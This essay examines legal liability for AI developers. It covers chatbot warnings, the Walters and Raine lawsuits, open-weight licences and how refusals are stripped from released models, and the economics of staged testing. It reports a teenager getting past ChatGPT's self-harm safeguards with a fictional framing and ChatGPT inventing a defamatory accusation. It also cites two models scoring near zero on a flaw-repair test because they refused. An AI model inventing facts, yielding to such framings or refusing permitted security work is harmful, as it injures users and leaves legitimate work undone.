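The Texas Supreme Court followed the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998). A 16-inch tyre exploded and injured a mechanic who was fitting it to a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The manufacturer still lost because there was evidence of a safer design that its competitors already used. Another case involved a machine with a sign warning people to keep ten feet away. An appeals court in the District of Columbia held that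 warnings do not "immunize" the maker of a defectively designed product. It upheld a $16.7 million award, according to FindLaw.

An obvious danger doesn't excuse a bad design either, at least in many states. Minnesota's highest court ruled in 1976 that an injured person could not recover damages if the danger was obvious, but it overruled that decision six years later. Steenson explains that obviousness is now one factor among many. A developer could not end a case just by proving that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes.

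These rules help a plaintiff most when a safer design is feasible. No developer knows how to stop a language model from ever inventing facts, so a plaintiff who argues that the model should have made no mistakes will probably lose. Brindle's subscriber can propose a specific alternative, a chatbot that looks up doses in a checked drug table.

She could also argue that "Brindle can make mistakes" was too vague, because Brindle knew from its tests that the model got doses wrong. In a chatbot, warning and design overlap, because the developer can program the software to attach a specific caution to certain answers. If the caution does not appear, lawyers could call that a warning defect or a design defect. According to Jotwell, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the Third Restatement's rules on products, have come to think that lawyers overstate the differences between types of defect.

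### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings helped OpenAI win one of the first American defamation cases over a chatbot's output. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the accusation suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

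On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three reasons. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes these reasons as independent, so OpenAI would have won even if Cason had given the warnings no weight.

- **Meaning.** Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact without checking it. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about inaccurate answers, in words from the order that MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes. He also knew from experience that it made things up, and that the lawsuit was too recent for that version to know about.
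- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading, and Walters did not try to rebut this.
- **Damage.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm, and he had not made the request for a retraction that he needed to claim punitive damages.

OpenAI's terms of use also make users the owners of ChatGPT's output and responsible for it. OpenAI therefore argued that it had published nothing and called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool", according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. A Georgia judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. Cason's three reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour did not include the publication argument.

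Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to teach much. He points out that if disclaimers about errors were enough on their own, nobody could win a defamation case over something a chatbot made up. Cason relied on both the warnings and what Riehl already knew, and many users know less. In *Starbuck v. Google*, which allegedly involves millions of readers rather than one sceptical journalist, the judge has put off deciding what effect Google's warnings have.

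### Why Walters may not help in an injury case

A warning can directly affect a defamation claim because the claim depends on what the reader understood. A false accusation does little damage to the victim's reputation if nobody takes it as fact. By contrast, a claim over an injured liver doesn't depend on how a reasonable reader would interpret the answer.

The people who sue will also be different from Riehl, because a user who doubts a dangerous answer and checks it isn't injured and has no claim. The injury cases that reach court will therefore come mostly from people who missed the warning, ignored it or couldn't act on it. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the lung). OpenAI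 could argue that its warnings make him partly responsible, but not that he never believed the answer, as it argued about Riehl.

Cason's reasoning about fault is more likely to carry over to injury cases. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all because it knew the model would invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every error "no matter the care it took". If a judge in an injury case applied the same reasoning, the plaintiff would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, as Brindle's subscriber can with the drug table.

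Warnings about accuracy are even less relevant when the harm doesn't come from a false statement. If a companion chatbot encourages a lonely user to cut off his friends, he can't prevent the harm by checking the chatbot's facts.

### The terms of use in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it he was thinking about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents sued for themselves and on his behalf, claiming strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and warnings. They allege it discussed methods with him and helped him plan his death.

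In its response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI blamed the teenager's death at least partly on his own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes it. OpenAI cited terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited anyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, or bypassing its safeguards, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also cited its limitation of liability, which includes a clause about not relying on the chatbot's output.

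OpenAI's ban on self-harm may support an argument that Adam shared the blame, but it also makes his use of ChatGPT very hard to call unforeseeable, because a company bans suicidal use when it expects some users to be suicidal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam. If that is right, OpenAI had evidence about Adam in particular as well as about users in general.

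Adam's parents said he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". OpenAI can present this as a deliberate breach of its ban on avoiding safeguards. The family can reply that a safeguard a teenager can defeat with one sentence is badly designed, and that OpenAI must have expected people to try to get past it.

The limitation of liability is the weakest of OpenAI's arguments against the family's product claims, because of section 18. Adam was also a minor, and California law lets minors cancel most contracts. If a minor dies, his heirs can cancel them. The clause about relying on output also seems irrelevant, because the parents' main complaint is not that ChatGPT gave their son inaccurate information.

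OpenAI has a stronger argument about causation, which doesn't depend on the terms. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that, by his own account, he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. A jury could accept both claims and still find that the chatbot made things worse.

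In *Tomfohr v. Mayo Foundation* (1990), a Minnesota case that Steenson discusses, a psychiatric patient killed himself in a locked ward where the staff knew he was suicidal. The state's highest court did not let the hospital argue that he was at fault for his own death, because the hospital had a duty to protect him from exactly that harm. The court limited its ruling to those facts, and OpenAI never took Adam into its care as a hospital would. But Adam's family could use the same reasoning if they prove that OpenAI knew about his condition and could have intervened.

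As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the terms-of-use defence. The judge who coordinated *Raine* with other cases in February put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 such suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these suits that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will lose the protection of section 18 and will need other objections to the limitation of liability.

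### A fact the user can check

Warnings cost little, so they appeal both to developers that want to prevent injuries and to those that only want a legal defence. How much good a warning does depends on whether the user can act on it.

Warnings are well suited to questions about paracetamol because users can check the correct dose on the packet. The following figures are invented to compare the options. Suppose people ask Brindle's chatbot a million questions about doses each year, and wrong answers cause 40 serious injuries costing $1 million each. A general notice under every answer leads one user in ten to check. A specific notice that appears only with doses, "Compare this with the packet", leads half of them to check. Each check takes 30 seconds, so half a million checks take about 4,200 hours, worth roughly $80,000 at $20 an hour. A drug table costs Brindle $2 million a year and prevents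 nine injuries in ten.

| What Brindle does | Cost of precautions | Injuries a year | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 40 | $40 million |
| Adds the general notice | $0.02 million | 36 | $36 million |
| Adds the specific notice | $0.08 million | 20 | $20.1 million |
| Adds the drug table | $2 million | 4 | $6 million |
| Adds the table and the specific notice | $2.08 million | 2 | $4.1 million |

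Either notice costs about $4,200 for each injury it prevents, compared with about $56,000 for the drug table. But even with the specific notice, 20 people are injured each year. The table would prevent 18 of those injuries for $2 million. If a court accepted the notice as a complete defence, Brindle would have no legal reason to build the table.

Brindle would still have a reason to build the table if the notice only reduced each award. Suppose a quarter of the injured users win compensation, and juries cut the awards by 30% because the users didn't check the packet. With the notice alone, Brindle would expect to pay $3.5 million a year. The table would reduce that to $0.35 million, saving $3.15 million for a $2 million investment. So a developer can still have an incentive to invest in safety under a rule that makes users share the blame, as long as the rule doesn't reduce awards too much.

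States differ on whether users who fail to check a product should share the blame for the harm it causes. In 1977 Minnesota's highest court ruled that failing to inspect a product or guard against its defects should not count against consumers, because they should be able to rely on its safety. Steenson doubts that this ruling survived a state law passed the following year.

Brindle might also be tempted to put the specific notice on every answer, since another line of text costs it almost nothing. But after seeing it under recipes and film recommendations, many users would stop reading it, and it would become little better than the general one.

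### A user who cannot protect himself

Suppose a 15-year-old has talked to Brindle's chatbot about suicide most nights for a month. Brindle shows him a helpline number each time, and its terms forbid him to discuss self-harm. He can't remove the danger by checking the chatbot's answers, because the danger comes from his state of mind and how the chatbot responds to it. His distress also makes it harder to act on a warning.

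A helpline message is still worth showing, because some people will call. But it becomes less likely to help a particular user each time that user ignores it. If every message had an independent 5% chance of getting someone to seek help, 100 messages in a row would fail in fewer than 1 in 150 cases. So when 100 messages have failed, the person probably doesn't respond to them. OpenAI's count of more than 100 directions to seek help may therefore support the Raine family's case as well as OpenAI's, because it suggests that the company had plenty of evidence that the messages weren't working.

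Brindle has better options, but they cost more. It could train the model not to discuss methods even when a user claims to be writing a story, stop long conversations from drifting towards encouragement, or have trained staff review the most worrying ones. But novelists would get unnecessary refusals, adults would lose some privacy, and a boy whose conversation suddenly ended might feel more alone or move to a chatbot with no safeguards. A court should weigh these drawbacks before it decides that a safer design was feasible. The terms of use don't reduce any of them, and a ban that Brindle never enforces won't protect the boy.

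A warning can still help if it reaches someone who can act, such as a parent. Alerting a parent after a child's third conversation about suicide might be more useful than showing the child another helpline message, although it could put the child at risk if the parent is part of the problem. Parents also need information before their children start using a chatbot. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, aged 15, after conversations with ChatGPT. His father Charbel, one of the plaintiffs in San Francisco, told a reporter that the family had felt Mathias was "totally safe" with it.

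## How open weights change liability and care

A developer can alert a parent about a child's conversations only if those conversations pass through its own computers. If the child runs a downloaded copy of the model at home, the developer never sees the conversations, and fixes to the hosted chatbot don't reach that copy.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't patch or withdraw the copies that other people hold. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that this made California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, impossible for developers of open models to satisfy, because the bill would have given them duties that continued after release. The law can excuse developers from what they can no longer do, or it can require more care before they release the weights.

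### The licences for Ergo and Mistral Large 4

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and agents, on 1 December 2026. The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. Both models have roughly a trillion parameters, and the companies let ordinary businesses use, alter and pass on the weights for free.

*Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls Amazon's licence generous but not open source. Mistral adapted its licence from the MIT licence, a short text that programmers have long used for free software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*).

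| | Ergo | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling hosted access to the model | Needs an agreement with Amazon if the seller's whole group has revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Needs a licence from Mistral, whatever the seller's size |
| Removing safeguards | Forbidden if deliberate | No condition |
| Decisions about credit, medicine, jobs or law | Need human oversight, testing and notices to users | No condition |
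| Users under 18 | Not intended for them | No condition |

Amazon's ban on removing safeguards had little effect. By 2 December, the day after the release, Cornelißen reported that altered copies were circulating on Hugging Face. KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* points out that Amazon can't see a model running on someone else's servers. The rule about selling access is much easier to enforce, because a company that sells access has to advertise. The rule also keeps larger hosting companies from competing freely with Amazon, which sells access to Ergo on its own cloud. That makes the release look commercial, which is a requirement under both section 20(b) of the Restatement and the EU Directive.

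The ban could still help Amazon in court, as evidence that whoever removed the safeguards broke the rules. But like OpenAI's ban on self-harm, it also suggests that the company expected people to try what it had banned.

Both companies leave much of the responsibility to the people who run the weights. Amazon tells them to test the model and add suitable guardrails, according to KBY Technologies. Amazon also states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The standard MIT licence supplies software "as is" and disclaims liability, but the disclaimer offers little protection against claims by injured third parties.

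### What a refusal rate measures

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, averaged over three public sets of test prompts. It measured 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two open Chinese models. These figures describe the models as their developers published them. A copy of Large 4 retrained to stop refusing would score much lower, so the test is more informative about Mistral's hosted version than about downloaded copies.

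Mistral did run a more relevant check before releasing the weights. As it announced in October, it gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities, which was closer to what an attacker would end up with. In the preview, the model solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a set of problems from security competitions, so an altered copy could be quite useful to a criminal.

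A model's size gives some protection against abuse. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's latest data-centre chips, so most people will use it through a hosting company that can watch for abuse. But others can shrink or convert a model after its release. For example, Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* is a copy of Large 4 converted for llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own machine.

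### Choi's argument against immunity for open release

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues against any policy exception to negligence that courts might make for developers that publish their weights. Choi thinks liability shouldn't depend on openness at all. Critics of open models instead argue about whether a given model deserves the "open source" label, because people tend to assume that the label brings immunity.

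Choi traces the supposed exception to charitable immunity, a doctrine that American courts have largely abandoned. In 1876, Massachusetts's highest court refused to let a patient sue a charity hospital over the treatment of his broken leg. It reasoned that donors had given their money to help the sick, and paying damages would divert that money. Other states followed, but from the 1940s courts increasingly rejected the doctrine. A careless charity injures people as badly as a careless business does, and it can buy insurance. In Choi's view, the ordinary reasons for requiring due care still apply to a developer that donates a model to the public, even though the donation may be generous and very useful.

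This argument is convincing as far as it goes, and it applies even more strongly to Amazon and Mistral, which aren't charities. But developers seldom need to ask for immunity, because they already have the defences that Nobel and colleagues list. Developers can argue that the loss was purely financial, that the licence disclaimed liability, that they gave up control and so somebody else caused the harm, or that nobody can build a safeguard that users can't remove. Choi's history shows that a gift can carry a duty of care, but a victim must still prove that a breach of that duty caused her injury.

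Legislatures have sometimes limited donors' liability. Under a 1996 US federal law, people who donate food in good faith to non-profit organisations are liable only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. A similar rule for open model weights could excuse a volunteer who missed an obscure flaw, but not a company that ignored its own alarming test results.

### Benefits, hobbyists and free speech

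One reply to Choi is that an open model brings large benefits that its developer is never paid for. Mistral gives the example of security staff, who often have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it. Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and fixing flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused. If a hospital uses the downloaded weights to repair its systems, its patients benefit and Mistral may earn nothing.

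We can test this reply with the earlier example of a developer choosing its care level, in which efficient care cost $23 million and left $10 million of expected harm. Suppose an open release would earn the developer $5 million and bring everyone else $60 million in benefits. With efficient care, the release would make society $32 million better off. But the developer would have to spend $23 million to earn $5 million, so even under a negligence rule it would not release the weights.

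Immunity is a bad solution because the developer might then spend nothing on care. Expected harm would be $100 million, and the release would leave society $35 million worse off. The benefits the developer isn't paid for are a good reason to subsidise care rather than grant immunity, and in this example it would be better for a government or foundation to pay for the testing.

A second reply, from Nobel and colleagues, is that a blunt rule could leave the field to large companies because small teams lack the money and insurance to survive a lawsuit. But reasonable care varies with the danger, and a court should expect much less of someone who trains a small model to write poems. Hobbyists also don't train models like Large 4, for which Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia processors. Still, they do retrain large models after release, and even a successful defence costs money. Public Knowledge (2024),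 a consumer group, discussed a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing. Such a rule might suit small teams if the required tests were cheap and clearly defined.

The third reply is that publishing weights is a form of free speech. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, warned that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. American courts have treated source code as speech, because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

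Model weights seem to have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, since nobody can read a trillion numbers for their ideas. No court appears to have ruled on this. Unlike a ban, a negligence claim doesn't stop anyone from publishing. But the First Amendment can also limit damages, so a developer could still raise it as a defense after an injury.

### Liability that depends on the component

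Nobel and colleagues think the law currently rewards the wrong kind of openness. A developer that publishes dangerous weights gives up control of them and can then use its lack of control as a defence, while a developer that publishes its safety tests gives plaintiffs documents to use against it. Nobel and colleagues propose a research agenda that would treat each part of an AI system separately.

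| Part of the system, or person | Possible change to the law |
|---|---|
| High-risk weights or data, published without safeguards | Fewer defences for reckless release when someone suffers physical or emotional harm |
| Material needed to audit and improve a system, such as safety evaluations | Safe harbours, so that publishing it is less risky |
| Companies that host open models | Liability where they could have foreseen and prevented misuse |
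| People and firms that use open models | A duty to inquire, for example by reading the model card, that grows with the danger of the use |
| Employees who know of a danger | Better protection for whistleblowers |

Amazon has published Ergo's weights, but the licence forbids using the model to reconstruct the training data. Under this approach, Amazon might face more liability if it released the weights recklessly, and might get some protection for letting auditors inspect the data.

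It is hard to decide what counts as reckless because weights help with auditing as well as misuse. Outside researchers need them for some of the most useful safety work, such as studying how a model represents a dangerous idea internally. Liability for hosts has a similar problem. Hugging Face could remove an altered copy of Ergo after a complaint, but a platform that feared lawsuits might remove every altered model, including harmless ones. Nobel and colleagues acknowledge that host liability could discourage essential services.

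### From the developer to the user

Suppose Brindle publishes the weights of its model, which refuses to recommend doses of medicine. A hobbyist trains away the refusals and posts the new copy for free. Dosewell, a start-up with two employees and $100,000 in the bank, builds a paid medicine app on the hobbyist's copy. A man asks the app about painkillers for his mother and gives her twice the safe dose. She suffers $2 million in losses and sues Brindle, the hobbyist and Dosewell.

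Her best claim is against Dosewell. It sold the app, chose a model that somebody had stripped of its safeguards, and could have tested it on a few common medicines. The hobbyist sold nothing, so he probably faces only a negligence claim. He may also be anonymous or live abroad.

Brindle's liability depends partly on the rules for component suppliers. Under section 5 of the Third Restatement, a supplier that took no substantial part in building its component into the product is liable only if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. Brindle never worked with Dosewell, so the mother would have to argue that the weights were defective because the refusals were so easy to remove.

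Brindle would answer that the hobbyist had substantially modified its model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Courts in many other states ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. Ergo's safeguards were removed within a day, so a developer would struggle to argue that such a change was unforeseeable.

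Even New York has exceptions. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a worker pursue a claim over a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the maker deliberately designed it to be used without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court held that a maker may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard, even when it isn't liable for the altered design.

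Open weights resemble the forklift more than the moulding machine, because developers publish them partly so that others can retrain them. Amazon allows customers to adjust Ergo's safety behaviour for uses such as content moderation, but forbids them to bypass its safeguards. A court would have to decide whether a developer that invites one kind of change is responsible for another kind made with much the same technique.

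The EU Product Liability Directive places more of the responsibility on whoever modifies a product. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer, but is not liable for defects in parts the modification did not affect. If Dosewell had retrained the model itself, it would count as the manufacturer, though Brindle could still be liable for a dosing error already present in Brindle's original weights.

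### Criminals and insolvent defendants

Criminals also use open models. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, whose makers built it on the open model GPT-J to write malware and convincing phishing emails. A victim could sue GPT-J's developers only by arguing that they should have guarded against somebody else's crime.

Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, someone else's crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. For example, leaving a loaded gun in a playground is careless because someone may fire it. Cornelißen reports that Mistral has said its model might make attacks on other people's systems easier. That statement would make it hard for Mistral to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

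Foreseeability may not be enough to create a duty of care when many people stand between the developer and the victim. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had marketed and distributed their guns carelessly. New York's highest court found no duty, partly because each gun had passed through several people before reaching the killer. The developer of a downloaded model can defend itself on the same ground. But a gun maker sells through licensed dealers, whereas a developer that posts weights online chooses to supply anybody who wants them. A court could reasonably treat that choice as the careless act.

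The mother in the Dosewell case also faces a practical problem because Dosewell can't pay its full share. If a jury awards her $2 million and gives Dosewell 60% of the blame, the hobbyist 30% and Brindle 10%, what she recovers depends on her state's rules for dividing damages. Where each defendant owes only its own share, Brindle pays $200,000, Dosewell pays at most $100,000, and the hobbyist pays nothing if he or she has disappeared. Where the defendants are jointly liable, she can also collect from Brindle what the other two don't pay, which could bring Brindle's total to $1.9 million. California mixes the two rules, with joint liability for losses such as medical bills but generally not for pain and suffering.

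Joint liability gives the victim more money and gives Brindle a reason to prevent harm downstream. As the earlier calculations showed, a developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm may spend very little on preventing it. But joint liability can also make a company pay almost all the damages for a small mistake. DuPont and other suppliers stopped supplying implant makers because of the legal risk. A developer could likewise keep its weights private, which would be good for safety only if the model was too dangerous to publish.

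### When nobody can tell which model it was

In the Dosewell case, the mother knows whose model the app used, but Ramakrishnan points out that victims of open models often won't know whose model was involved. Developers have usage logs for hosted models but not for downloaded ones. If a criminal empties someone's bank account with an AI-written program, the victim may never learn which model wrote it. Because the developer of an open model is harder to sue, liability can favour the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence counters this better than strict liability does.

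An example supports him. Suppose Brindle would earn the same from a hosted model as from open weights. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | Hosted | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 20 | 50 |
| Share of the harm that victims can trace to Brindle | 80% | 10% |
| Cost of monitoring | 2 | 0 |
| Brindle's total under strict liability | 18 | 5 |
| Its total under negligence, if publishing the weights was careless | 2 | 5 |
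| Its total under negligence, if publishing the weights was reasonable | 2 | 0 |

Under strict liability, Brindle saves 13 by releasing the weights openly, even though this does 30 more harm than hosting the model. Under negligence, it owes nothing for harm from a hosted model that it monitors carefully, so it has no large liability to avoid by releasing the weights. If a court would find the open release careless, hosting is cheaper by 3.

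Brindle's incentive depends on that finding. If courts accept publication as reasonable, Brindle saves 2 by publishing, as the last row shows. To remove that saving, courts would have to be willing to say that some models should stay on the developer's computers.

The example also shows a weakness in Ramakrishnan's argument. Negligence doesn't make open models any easier to trace, and a victim must connect the defendant to her injury under either rule. Negligence favours hosting here mainly because the hosted developer avoids paying 16, which leaves the hosted model's victims uncompensated. If victims could trace only one thirtieth of the open model's harm, publishing would cost Brindle less than 1.7, and Brindle would publish even when doing so was careless.

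Courts could make causation easier to prove in negligence cases. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's highest court required the motel to prove that the missing lifeguard hadn't caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that carelessly publishes weights similarly gives up the logs that might have shown what happened. The analogy helps someone who can name the model but can't prove what it did much more than someone who can't name the model, because the plaintiffs in *Haft* knew whose pool it was.

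California has also let victims recover damages from several makers of the same drug, in proportion to each maker's market share, when the victims couldn't tell whose pills had harmed them. Those pills were interchangeable, whereas AI models differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In *Hamilton*, New York's highest court refused to extend market-share liability to guns, partly for a similar reason.

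Strict liability could also be adjusted. If victims can trace only a tenth of the harm, courts could multiply damages for the traced harm by ten, so that publishing would cost Brindle the full 50. This would require a good estimate of how much harm goes untraced, and the developer would have to be able to pay. Courts need less information to apply negligence, so Ramakrishnan probably has the stronger argument, but by less than the table suggests.

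The problem is also smaller for some kinds of harm. A company that builds an app usually knows which model it used, and a person who talks to a downloaded chatbot may have the conversation saved on her own computer. Anonymous attackers are the hardest to trace, but they can also hide behind false accounts on a hosted service.

### Precautions that must come before release

A developer of open weights has to do most of its safety work before release, and that work is worth more than the same work on a hosted model. For example, a flaw might cause $1 million of harm a month and be discovered after five months. On a hosted model, the developer fixes it at once, and the total harm is $5 million. If the weights are open, and half the users install the corrected version while the rest keep the old one until three years after release, the total harm is $20.5 million. A test that would certainly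 have found the flaw before release is therefore worth up to $5 million for the hosted model and $20.5 million for the open one, so a court should expect more testing before an open release.

Several precautions protect people from downloaded copies only if the developer takes them first:

- **Testing without safeguards.** The developer can strip the refusals from its own model and see what the result can do, because attackers will do the same.
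- **Choosing the training data.** It can leave out material such as detailed instructions for making weapons. Restoring missing knowledge is usually harder than undoing a refusal.
- **Hosting the model first.** A preview lets the developer watch real use while it can still withdraw the model.
- **Publishing less.** It can release a smaller model or keep the weights private.

After release, the developer can still publish corrected versions, warn users and ask platforms to take down dangerous copies, but these steps depend on other people's cooperation. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control, but generally not for an owner's failure to install one.

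Mistral ran its preview for 23 days before publishing the weights. It plans to strengthen Large 4's safeguards over the coming months, but Cornelißen notes that people who run the model themselves will benefit only if they install new versions. If an attacker used Large 4 to break into someone's systems, the victim's lawyer would ask why Mistral didn't finish that work before publishing the weights.

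Mistral could reply that waiting would have prevented little harm, because attackers could already download capable models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is a serious argument about causation if those models are equally useful for the same crime. It is weaker if the crime depends on an ability that only Large 4 has, and Mistral advertised Large 4 partly on its advances in cybersecurity.

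## How liability affects testing, early release and disclosure

Limited releases, such as Mistral's preview, give developers time to find faults before a model spreads. The main argument for treating them leniently is that some developers might skip the preview if each injury during it could cost them as much as one after a full launch.

### What a small release can reveal

Some harms appear only once the public is using a model. A tester who spends an afternoon with a companion chatbot won't come to depend on it, and a team of testers won't think of everything that a million users will ask. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued in an interview that the only way to deal with such risks is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

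Testing a model on a few users can reveal a flaw with much less harm than releasing it to everyone. Suppose Brindle has a new companion chatbot that would be worth $20 million a year to its users, and Brindle can collect all of that in subscriptions. There is a 20% chance that the chatbot has a hidden flaw that would do $150 million of harm in a year of full use. If Brindle launches to everyone, the expected harm in the first year is $30 million. If it spends that year testing the chatbot on 1% of its users, the expected harm is $0.3 million, and we assume the test reveals any flaw.

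In the second year, Brindle sells the chatbot to everyone only if it is sound. Over the two years, society gains $15.9 million if Brindle tests first, and $6 million if it launches to everyone and withdraws the chatbot after a bad first year.

This supports leniency less than it seems to, because a developer that had to pay for all the harm would weigh the same costs and benefits as society and would choose the test without special treatment. One further reason for leniency is that rival developers learn from the results without paying for them. Another is that legal costs and bad publicity can make an injury more expensive for the developer than for the victim. Both reasons are plausible, but they only justify leniency towards tests that are small and produce useful information, not towards a "research preview" open to anybody, which does about as much harm as a launch.

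### Why developers test too little

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modelled a developer that makes three choices. It first decides how novel to make its algorithm, knowing that a more novel one is more useful but could do harm that is harder to predict. It then either releases the algorithm to everyone or tries it on a small group (beta testing). Once the developer has learned how harmful the algorithm is, it either sells the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it.

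The developer suffers from the harm only as one member of society. For example, a program might be worth $10 to each user in a town of 1,000 people, including the developer. If each additional user costs everyone in town a cent, the total cost is $10, which cancels out that user's benefit. So the town would want a test whenever it expected the cost to be more than a cent per person. The developer counts only its own loss, and would release the program untested unless that loss was more than $10. It would also keep selling a program that a test had shown to be bad for the town, as long as its own loss stayed below $10.

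Liability closes this gap by making the developer pay for other people's losses, but only if the developer can pay in full. The table applies this to Brindle's companion chatbot, with expected gains over two years in millions of dollars.

| Whose gain | Launch to everyone at once | Test on 1% of users first |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 6.0 | 15.9 |
| Brindle, with no liability | 40.0 | 20.2 |
| Brindle, if it pays for all the harm | 6.0 | 15.9 |
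| Brindle, if it pays no more than it earns each year | 32.0 | 16.2 |
| Brindle, if it pays for all the harm but thinks a flaw is only 2% likely | 36.6 | 19.8 |

The fourth row follows Guerreiro and colleagues in capping the developer's payments at its revenue. The cap makes little difference once everyone knows about the flaw, because paying for a year of harm would take all of that year's revenue and Brindle would have no reason to keep selling. Before anyone knows, however, the cap lowers Brindle's expected payment from $30 million to $4 million (20% of $20 million), so Brindle skips the test. In their model, a developer protected by a cap also builds an algorithm that is too novel.

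In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues proposed requiring a test while keeping liability capped. The developer then makes the right choices whenever testing is worthwhile, and the regulator doesn't have to approve the release. Harmless models reach the public later, but they consider this a small drawback because a test usually takes up only a small part of an algorithm's useful life. That is less true of AI models that companies replace within months. A three-month test would take up a quarter of the life of a model that lasts a year.

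### Developers that are too optimistic

The 2026 version adds that developers may sincerely believe their models are safer than the rest of society thinks, a problem that remains even when they can pay full damages. In the last row of the table, Brindle can pay for any harm its model causes and knows it would have to, but it launches at once because it doesn't expect to owe anything. On these figures, any developer that puts the chance of a flaw below about 13% would do the same.

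A regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on the harm it expects. But to get developers' choices exactly right, the tax has to be higher for optimists than for pessimists. Since the regulator can't observe what developers believe, optimists would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the harm is uncertain enough to need a test. If it isn't, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone. If it is, the regulator limits the number of test users. After the test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will always want at least as many users as the limit allows.

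The limit matters because a test can be too big. In this version of the model, a test may reveal nothing, and each extra user improves the odds by less than the one before. Suppose a test on 10,000 users would certainly settle the question and a test on 2,500 would have an even chance of doing so. If the answer is worth $1 million and each test user adds $100 of expected harm (after subtracting the benefits), the best test size is 2,500 users. A developer that counts only half of that harm would choose 10,000. A developer left alone may therefore skip the test or run it on far too many people, as can easily happen with a public preview.

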